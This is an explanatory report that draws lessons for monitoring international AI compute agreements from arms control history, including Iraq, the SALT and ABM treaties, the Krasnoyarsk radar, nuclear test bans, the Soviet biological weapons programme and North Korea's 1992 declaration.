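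Rewards can encourage people to report violations. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers. Large rewards also give people a reason to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation. Someone reporting on their own government may want asylum more than money, especially if their family would also be in danger.

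Interviews can catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. If two engineers describe the same month's work differently, inspectors can ask for records. The IAEA has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, although other governments may distrust an unnamed source.

Baker and colleagues warn that all these methods may become less effective as AI systems take over engineering work. A project that once needed 500 people might need 50, and so face the much lower risk of exposure calculated above. It would still need leaders, and probably people to build and repair the data centre. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A state could remove that behaviour from its own systems, though this would involve a few more people who might talk.

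### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, citing those weapons as their main public justification. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

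Several pieces of evidence had seemed to support the judgement. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought, correctly, that they were more likely to be for ordinary rockets. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but he had invented the story. Satellite photographs showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots, and analysts took them for vehicles used to clean up chemical leaks.

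These signals were less independent than they looked. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and deceived inspectors afterwards, so analysts expected it to be cheating again and read each ambiguous clue that way. The clues then seemed to confirm one another. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that even an apparent increase in activity at suspected chemical sites may have been partly due to satellites photographing them more often.

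Missing records added to the suspicion. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Iraq said it had destroyed its old weapons in 1991, but it had done much of this in secret and could not produce adequate records. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, warned the Security Council in February 2003 not to assume that the missing agent existed. Monitors would need similar caution when AI chips are unaccounted for, since a company may have scrapped some, sold others or counted the same chips twice.

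UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. Before they withdrew in March, Blix's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction. This showed that they could detect a real violation. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported on 7 March that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

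American officials argued that Iraq was simply hiding its weapons well. That was possible, but inspections that could have found weapons and did not should have made their existence seem less likely. Suppose an analyst began with 80 per cent confidence that Iraq had banned weapons, and thought inspectors would have a 70 per cent chance of finding some if they existed. After the inspectors found none, the analyst's confidence should have fallen to

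(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 55 per cent.

Further inspections that found nothing would have lowered it more. Blix wanted several more months to inspect, but the invasion prevented that. More time might not have changed the outcome, because some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American soldiers.

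### Settling an ambiguous case

Inspectors can clear an innocent site much faster than satellites or intelligence agencies can. The site in the earlier example failed all three tests and had a 78 per cent chance of being covert. If inspectors would find a hidden cluster 90 per cent of the time, a visit that found nothing would lower that chance to about 26 per cent. A second such visit would lower it to about 3 per cent if it were independent of the first. If the operator had a concealed room that both teams were likely to miss, the second visit would lower the chance much less.

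Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors begin by asking for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If the answer did not settle the matter, monitors could check more chips or interview more staff at the site or company in question. The IAEA sometimes responds to a discrepancy by having a nuclear facility's operator establish its whole inventory again. This is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records, which should reduce false alarms.

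If doubts remained, the monitors could ask to see more sensitive information, such as the code that a data centre ran. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would stop any violation at the known sites, but it would do serious harm if the state was innocent and would not stop work at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state could not build a large violation from many small ones, each too uncertain to punish.

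In nuclear verification, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But a state may also refuse because it has unrelated military secrets or because it fears, as Iraq did, how an enemy would use what inspectors learned. Monitors could test these explanations by offering inspectors from a neutral country, or a visit limited to the power and cooling equipment. A state that rejected every alternative would look more suspicious than one that refused only the first request.

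## Arms limits monitored mostly from outside

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear forces without sending inspectors to each other's bases. In 1963 they banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and in 1972 they limited long-range missiles and missile defences. Both governments signed these agreements knowing they might miss small violations.

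### Silos, submarines and radars

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, at the end of the first SALT negotiations. One was a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the text with commentary, the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including some unfinished. Neither side could start building another fixed launcher after 1 July. Each could add missile tubes on submarines, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but had to dismantle an older launcher for each tube it added.

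The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each side defend two areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles per area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area (both texts are reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The treaty also required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. A country could stockpile interceptors in warehouses, but the radars they needed took years to build, and the construction was visible. Restricting the radars gave each side years of warning if the other began a nationwide defence.

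Analysts could count silos and submarines from satellite photographs because a silo stays in one place and takes months to dig, and a missile submarine has to leave its shipyard and return to port. The American CORONA satellites photographed large areas of Soviet territory from 1960, and the GAMBIT satellites took sharper pictures of selected sites from 1963. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes a 1968 intelligence report stating that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes of long-range missiles in the past year. Analysts were confident of this because they believed CORONA would have photographed any new complex.

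Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, thought the negotiators expected too much. One wrote that a colleague on the verification team needed to "temper the optimism". The agreement left out much of what satellites could not detect. The United States wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the final text did not cover them.

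The agreement also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which a photograph of a closed silo does not show. Negotiators considered banning tests of multiple-warhead missiles, but American spy satellites also released several objects, the capsules that returned their film to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported in 1969 that he could not find a verifiable way to distinguish these releases from warhead tests. During the 1970s, the two countries added thousands of warheads to their permitted launchers. A cap on AI chips could similarly lead developers to work harder on better algorithms, which are harder to monitor.

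The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, dealt with this problem through a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Monitors could then apply the rule by watching tests and counting launchers, without opening any missiles. An AI agreement could similarly treat every data centre above a certain power as full of AI chips unless its owner showed otherwise.

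### Rules against hiding

Under both 1972 agreements, each side would monitor the other with its own national technical means, would not interfere with the other side's means, and would not deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded the other side's monitoring. Blinding a satellite with a laser would count as interference, and putting a false roof over a new silo would count as concealment. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under cover could continue to do so.

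The two governments discussed suspected violations in a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. A State Department report of July 1979, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing, describes how this worked. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos of an unusual design at several Soviet launch sites. Silos for extra missiles would have broken the freeze, but the Soviet Union said these were protected launch-control posts. The United States gradually came to accept this explanation and closed the matter in 1977.

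In 1974 the Soviet Union began hiding more of its missile work. The United States could still verify the arms agreements, but American officials feared that this would change if the concealment kept spreading, and they raised it with the Soviet side. By early 1975, American officials no longer saw the concealment expanding, though the report does not show that the complaint was the reason.

The State Department also had an interest in showing that the commission worked, because it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, later argued that the Carter administration had settled its concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". The newspaper also reported that the Soviet Union was encoding the radio signals from its missile tests,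 despite a loosely worded promise in SALT II. The encoding could prevent the United States from telling whether a missile was a forbidden new type or a permitted modification.

The American government was relying on satellites that it would not admit to having, which caused a political problem at home. In 1969 NASA proposed an open satellite system used only to verify treaties, but other officials did not take up the idea. President Carter acknowledged the photographic satellites in 1978. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, attributes his decision mainly to the need to persuade the public that the United States could monitor the SALT agreements. Commercial satellites now do some of what NASA proposed, and anyone can buy their images of data centres.

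The United States and China could adopt similar rules for AI without admitting inspectors. They could promise not to disguise cooling equipment, falsify electricity records or block the signals that locate chips. But an exemption for existing construction practices would be a problem, because some ordinary data centres, such as Amazon's, already have no obvious external fans.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

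In the late 1970s, Soviet planners wanted an early-warning radar to cover a gap to the north-east, where American submarines could launch missiles from the Pacific. The ABM Treaty allowed sites such as the Arctic city of Norilsk, but builders there would have faced brutal weather and had little infrastructure. A site in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia, far from the north-eastern coast, would be much cheaper. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the arms control scholar Michael Krepon draws on an account by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They say Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff settled the argument in favour of the cheaper site. The government would claim the radar was for tracking objects in space.

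An American satellite first photographed the radar in July 1983, when clouds hid one of its two main buildings. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared the site with similar Soviet radars and estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years. The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia, so its location and direction both broke the treaty.

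The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984. Some American officials feared that the radar could manage a nationwide missile defence. The government's own photo analysts thought it was for early warning, because its antennas had the same tilt as those of other Soviet early-warning radars. The Federation of American Scientists argued that a single huge and vulnerable radar would make little strategic difference in any case. But the treaty did not allow either kind of radar at that site.

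The Soviet Union maintained for years that the radar was for space tracking, though some officials knew this was false. In a note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that building it contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Soviet officials responded to American complaints with accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 they let members of the US Congress tour the site, which was highly unusual for a secret military installation.

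The dispute then began to obstruct other agreements. At a treaty review in 1988, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviet Union stopped construction and offered to turn the site into a space research centre, but the United States still demanded that it dismantle the radar.

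Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze privately admitted the violation to the American secretary of state, James Baker, in September 1989. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that a structure "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers began dismantling the station in May 1990, almost seven years after the satellite found it.

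### Why detection did not deter

The satellites detected the radar early enough to meet the standard of adequate verification. American officials expected it to start operating in 1987, four years after they discovered it, and the Soviet Union would have needed many more interceptors to defend the whole country. Yet Soviet planners seem to have thought they could explain the radar away and keep it, since they could hardly have expected to hide a building 86 metres high.

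The deterrence formula used earlier assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain from cheating. If the violator keeps the gain, as Lazear's speeding drivers do, cheating is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the cheaper site was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, and its leaders expected a penalty of 5. Even if discovery was certain, they would have had a net gain of 5. A penalty of 20 would have deterred them at any chance of discovery above 50 per cent.

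Savel'yev and Detinov say that nobody foresaw such serious political complications. If so, the Soviet leaders misjudged the penalty, and better satellites would not have changed their minds. The penalty became large only because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces.

Monitoring may still have helped deter a worse violation. The Soviet Union never built the nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent, although cost and technical difficulty may have been reason enough not to.

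A violation of AI limits could do much more harm before a dispute like this ended. The radar was found at least two years after work on it began, and a data centre found that late might already be training a model. Copies of the model would survive even if the owner dismantled the data centre years later.

### Why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in August 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Tests in these places produce radioactive debris, flashes of light or underwater sound that instruments can detect from far away. American Vela satellites monitored for the flashes.

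Underground nuclear tests and earthquakes both send out seismic waves, and in 1963 scientists could not always tell them apart. The United States and Britain wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963, the Americans were asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union, which saw inspections as a cover for spying, would allow at most three. The governments left underground tests out of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

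Another option was to ban only the tests that monitors could detect. In 1960, President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on underground tests that caused tremors above magnitude 4.75. The United States and the Soviet Union returned to this idea in 1974, when they agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT.

That limit produced a long dispute over whether the Soviet Union was exceeding it. Seismic waves fade more under the American test site in Nevada than under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. A commonly used formula for explosions in hard rock is

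magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

Analysts who failed to correct for a 0.35 difference in magnitude would mistake a 150-kiloton test for one of about 440 kilotons. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle how to convert magnitudes into yields. Monitors of data centres could make a similar mistake if they converted a site's power into computing capacity without knowing which chips it used.

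### How small a test can monitors detect?

Seismologists gradually became better at distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while most earthquakes happen when blocks of rock slide past each other. Earthquakes therefore usually produce stronger surface waves, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth, than explosions do. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. More stations, and groups of sensors that filter out background noise, helped scientists apply these tests to weaker tremors.

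The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is already operating. Baker describes about 300 stations that detect waves in the ground, air and sea, and radioactive material in the air. Negotiators designed the network to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and it now does better than that in most places. More than 20 of its seismic stations recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, although the network was unfinished and the test was probably smaller than 1 kiloton. Baker finds no known major failures, but few governments are known to have tried to evade the network, and a successful hidden test would not appear in its record.

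The most serious way to evade the network is decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. In a 1966 American experiment, this weakened the seismic signal about 70-fold. By the formula above, a 1-kiloton test in hard rock has a magnitude of about 4.5, which decoupling would reduce to about 2.6. Over a million earthquakes a year fall between magnitude 2 and 3, compared with about 13,000 between 4 and 5, so monitors would have far more tremors to rule out.

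Decoupling is also difficult. About a kilometre down in salt, a 1-kiloton explosion needs a cavity roughly 50 metres across. Builders would have to remove about 65,000 cubic metres of salt without attracting attention, and a 5-kiloton test would require five times as much. They would also have to prevent radioactive gas from leaking, and predict the yield accurately enough to avoid making the cavity too small.

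*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a 2012 report by the US National Academies, reviewed these problems and concluded that the network could detect unmuffled explosions well below 1 kiloton worldwide. Even with full decoupling, a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection to 10 per cent or less. This estimate assumed properly calibrated stations and included data from regional networks.

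According to the report, Russia and China were the countries most capable of hiding a small test. But both already had long experience of testing, and they would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to develop new kinds of strategic weapons. Monitors would probably detect tests of that size. Less experienced countries would find concealment harder. The Academies judged that the United States would probably not need to resume its own tests in response to hidden testing.

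The treaty's supporters therefore accept the risk that monitors might miss a very small explosion, even though the treaty forbids it. Critics find that risk unacceptable, and doubts about verification helped persuade the US Senate to reject the treaty in 1999. In February 2026, the American government accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. The monitoring organisation said its stations had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but that it could not determine their cause from the data.

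### How AI compares

Outside monitoring worked in these cases because the objects or explosions were large enough to detect and had few civilian counterparts, and because cheating offered little quick advantage. The table compares these cases with AI facilities.

| Activity | Can outsiders detect it? | What else could it be? | How soon could cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building missile silos | Yes, during construction | Very little | After years, if the cheat builds enough |
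| Building a large radar | Yes, during construction | A space-tracking radar | After years, with many interceptors |
| Testing above 1 kiloton | Usually, from seismic waves | An earthquake or mine blast | After several tests |
| Running 100,000 H100s | Probably, unless well hidden | A commercial data centre or factory | After hours to months |
| Running 16 H100s | Probably not | Ordinary business equipment | After years, but sooner as methods improve |

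The largest data centres are about as easy to find as missile silos. AI chips are harder to find because there are millions of them, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had about 2,700 land-based launchers between them in 1972. A small cluster is more like the mobile missiles that SALT I left out, because its owner can put it in an ordinary building and move it later.

Civilian use is a bigger obstacle. Missile silos have no commercial use, but companies build most large data centres, so finding one does not reveal a violation. Two governments argued for six years over even a single ambiguous radar. According to Garwin and Sagdeev, the ABM Treaty forbade everything it did not specifically permit, so monitors did not have to prove what an unlisted installation was for. MIRI's 16-chip limit similarly applies whatever the chips are used for. That would help if monitors found a hidden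 cluster, but not if someone misused a registered one.

Baker compares AI chips with the materials used in civilian nuclear energy, which can also have military uses. Governments relied on IAEA inspectors rather than satellites to check those materials, and the methods Baker recommends for chips also require access to the hardware.

Cheating on the 1972 agreements would also have brought an advantage only slowly. If the Soviet Union had secretly built 50 more silos, it would have increased its land-based launchers by only 3 per cent, and the United States would have had years to respond. A large data centre could pass the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty within hours, so the violation might be over before a satellite detected the centre's heat.

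This matters less under an agreement like Plan A, where a cheater might need years to catch up with the declared projects, so outside monitoring could be nearly as useful as it was for missile silos. Under a ban on all frontier training, governments would have much less reason to tolerate a small hidden project than a small nuclear test.

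## Weapons programmes that partial verification missed or found late

A state can enrich uranium or grow anthrax inside an ordinary-looking building, which makes such programmes more like a clandestine AI project than missile silo construction is. Iraq enriched uranium a short walk from reactors that inspectors regularly visited. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons under a treaty that provided for no inspectors. North Korea gave inspectors a false history of its plutonium, but they detected the deception within months.

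### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, except five established nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium in other buildings there. Enriching uranium for a bomb means raising its share of uranium-235 from under 1 per cent to about 90.

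Davis and Kay (1992), who worked as inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA's job was to account for declared nuclear material, not to search facilities, so its inspectors could meet all their targets without entering the building next to the one that held the material. The agency had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used it, and no government had given it evidence that would have justified one in Iraq. Iraqi scientists put uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and secretly used it to make about 3 grams of plutonium.

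Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they chose secret enrichment after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. From 1982 they concentrated on electromagnetic separation, which fires a beam of uranium through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, which separates it from the rest. The United States had used this method for its first atomic bomb and then given it up as inefficient. Iraq started from the published American data and improved the machines with modern electronics.

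Intelligence agencies and independent experts did not expect anyone to choose such an old method, and Davis and Kay call this a major error. Export controls also did not cover the parts. Iraq ordered rough castings for the huge iron magnets from Europe, in a form that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. Monitors of AI could make a similar mistake if they looked only for the newest chips in large clusters, because a violator might use older chips and slower training methods.

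The main plant, at Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to run about 125,000 H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts a chip assumed earlier. A Yugoslav company put up the buildings, and Iraq copied them at a second site, Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences to mark it as a weapons site, although the army had closed off the surrounding area. During the war, American analysts thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. They realised its importance only after an aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment.

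Iraq worried about discovery and rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. Export monitoring therefore led Iraq to choose a different method, but not to give up the programme. Iraqi buyers also obtained many controlled goods for centrifuges through middlemen, which must have encouraged them.

### How the programme came to light

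After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. On 19 April 1991, Iraq said it had no banned nuclear material. Iraq amended that declaration eight days later, but acknowledged only what the IAEA already knew about and a peaceful research programme, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

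The first inspection team reached Iraq in May. At Tarmiya it found a building with an enormous power supply but could not tell whether the building had ever held equipment. During the visit, an electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His account made the evidence much easier to interpret. Meanwhile, Iraqi crews were burying large round objects, digging them up and driving them from place to place.

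Inspectors in Iraq who gave at least six hours' notice found nothing. At one military base, guards kept them out for three days, and by then it was empty. On 28 June they arrived without notice at another base, near Fallujah. The guards refused to let them in but let some of them climb a water tower, and from it they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Team members drove round the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. On 7 July, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the Iraqi foreign minister sent the UN an account of what he still called a peaceful programme. Iraq denied working on the weapon itself until October, after inspectors had seized bomb design reports in Baghdad.

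Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. When the Gulf War began, eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were running, and Iraq was perhaps 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists reports that several experts thought Iraq could have built a device sooner, in six to 24 months, by seizing the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. A government under an AI agreement might likewise find it quicker to take over its declared chips than to finish a secret data centre.

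Peacetime monitors had none of the powers that inspectors used to expose Iraq's programme. Iraq had to accept unlimited inspections because it had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. Without those inspections, the plant might have kept operating undetected for an unknown length of time.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded by giving inspectors new methods and wider rights. One method was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories measure the uranium in individual particles. Enrichment releases tiny particles that settle on walls, machines and clothing, where they can survive cleaning. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with 20 per cent uranium-235 must have been enriched. Because Iraq did its early work at Tuwaitha, samples from there might have exposed the programme years sooner. Computing leaves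 no such residue. The nearest equivalent is the data and records stored on a machine, which its operator can erase.

In 1997 the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its existing agreement. The older agreements let inspectors check whether a state's declaration was accurate. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains that the protocol was meant to show whether the declaration was also complete. The protocol was a response to Romania as well as Iraq. Under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania had secretly separated plutonium at a laboratory the IAEA inspected, while the inspectors were away.

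According to Baker, the protocol also requires states to declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and the other buildings at their nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. A state that says it cannot provide that access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. More than half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol, but the treaty does not require them to, and others have not.

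Even with these powers, the IAEA cannot thoroughly search a country for hidden sites on its own. Baker finds that it depends on tips from national intelligence agencies and seems to have no substitute for them. Inspectors check the tips, which gives the results a credibility that a rival government's accusation would lack.

Baker knows of no major failure where the protocol applies, while the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the stronger systems. Even if monitors had caught three out of three, their true chance of catching each one could be as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate they would still catch all three 5 per cent of the time.

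### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that Soviet leaders decided on a large new programme between 1969 and 1971, before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It would genetically engineer microbes to be better suited to war than natural ones. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose vaccine and medicine research gave it an innocent reason to have laboratories and fermentation tanks. The whole programme may have employed up to 65,000 people.

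The Soviet programme had motives beyond the state's military interests. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the leadership, wanted to modernise Soviet biology and knew that generals could get money for it. According to one perhaps apocryphal story, he said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. The deterrence formula covers gains and losses to the state as a whole, but an adviser may push for a violation because he and his colleagues stand to gain, while the rest of the country bears the penalty.

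The lack of verification also made it easier to believe that the other side was cheating. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and journalists watched the destruction of the stocks. A Soviet delegation that visited former weapons laboratories in 1972 complained that the tour had been superficial. In mandatory briefings, the KGB told Soviet scientists that the United States was still developing such weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the claim was false. But the scientists and many military planners could not check it, and those who believed it had less reason to object.

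In April 1979, anthrax broke out near a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the National Security Archive puts the deaths at at least 68. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson considered this explanation plausible until he was able to investigate on the spot in 1992, so the Guardian (2001) overstates the case when it writes that Western experts never accepted it. Meselson's team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The outbreak had been a strong clue for 13 years, but outsiders had no right to visit the city and settle the matter.

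Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to FAS, he described a programme ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1992 and gave more details. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the treaty and ordered an end to it. Russian officials have since resumed denying that it was offensive, and the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

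The treaty's members then tried to add verification. Government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to medical examinations of staff, and reported in 1993 that some would be useful. Negotiations from 1995 produced a draft under which inspectors would visit declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not improve compliance and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk. Meselson and others criticised the decision. The members have still not agreed on a verification system.

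### Can a large workforce keep a secret?

The Soviet programme suggests that each person's chance of exposing a secret project in a closed state is much lower than the 0.1 per cent per year used for illustration in the earlier section on human sources. A lower figure weakens the argument, often made by supporters of partial monitoring, that somebody always talks.

If an average of 30,000 people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1989, and Pasechnik was the first to expose it convincingly, there was one exposure in 480,000 person-years. Most of those people may have known too little to reveal anything useful, so a fairer estimate might count only the specialists in deadly pathogens. FAS puts their number at 1,000 to 2,000, and the higher figure gives one exposure in 32,000 person-years. The table applies each rate to a three-year secret AI project with 500 staff.

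| Basis for the estimate | Yearly chance that one person exposes the project | Chance of exposure over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier illustration | 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| Soviet specialists only | 1 in 32,000 | 5% |
| All Soviet staff | 1 in 480,000 | 0.3% |

One defection is a very small sample. If the true rates were five times higher, the last two figures would be about 21 and 1.5 per cent. The estimates also leave out emigrants and agents who may have supplied useful fragments earlier. Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can keep a large secret. Iraq's programme is also evidence against that claim. It employed about 27,000 people, and Western governments learned what the plant at Tarmiya was for only after bombing it.

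Both governments could punish a suspected informer's family, and few of their scientists could travel. Pasechnik defected while at a scientific conference abroad. He said that for a long time he did not know the work was illegal, so secrecy may have kept staff from realising there was anything to report. A company in a democracy would have much less control over its employees, and many AI researchers change jobs often or have friends at rival companies.

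A small AI research project could still be harder to find than these programmes were. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few of them. The paper suggests that governments could run sting operations, posing as a secret project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to supply it. This might deter researchers even if no employee informed on a real project, because anyone who received an illegal offer could not be sure whether it came from the government.

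### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA did not take effect until April 1992, nearly five years late. In May, North Korea declared its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium. Officials said they had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, in a building they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the country's foreign minister told American visitors that May that the IAEA could see "anything it likes".

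Plutonium from a reactor contains a record of when someone last purified it. One type, plutonium-241, gradually turns into another element, americium-241, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up. A laboratory can therefore date the separation by measuring how much has formed since. With t as the number of years,

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1,

because half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Material from a single operation should give a single date. The agency's results pointed to several operations, reportedly in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

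The declared waste did not match the declared plutonium either. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be other plutonium and other waste that had not been declared, but the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but Blix said that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, hiding 60 grams would have left North Korea with about 12 cubic metres of extra waste, and hiding 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity, would have left it with 1,600. Inspectors could therefore learn a great deal from North Korea's waste storage sites.

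American satellite images showed two likely waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors had visited one in September 1992 and seen what looked like a single-storey building containing military equipment. Earlier images showed that it also had a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees. Inspectors recognised it partly because its layout resembled that of a waste store they knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq.

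North Korea's leaders have never explained what they expected from inspectors. Before 1992 they had dealt with the IAEA mainly over one small research reactor, and Iraq had recently shown how easy it was to deceive the agency. They may have expected inspectors only to weigh the plutonium and compare it with the paperwork. If so, they misjudged the agency, which had improved its methods since the Gulf War. The new methods helped expose North Korea's false declaration but came too late to deter it, since the country had separated the plutonium before the 1992 inspections began.

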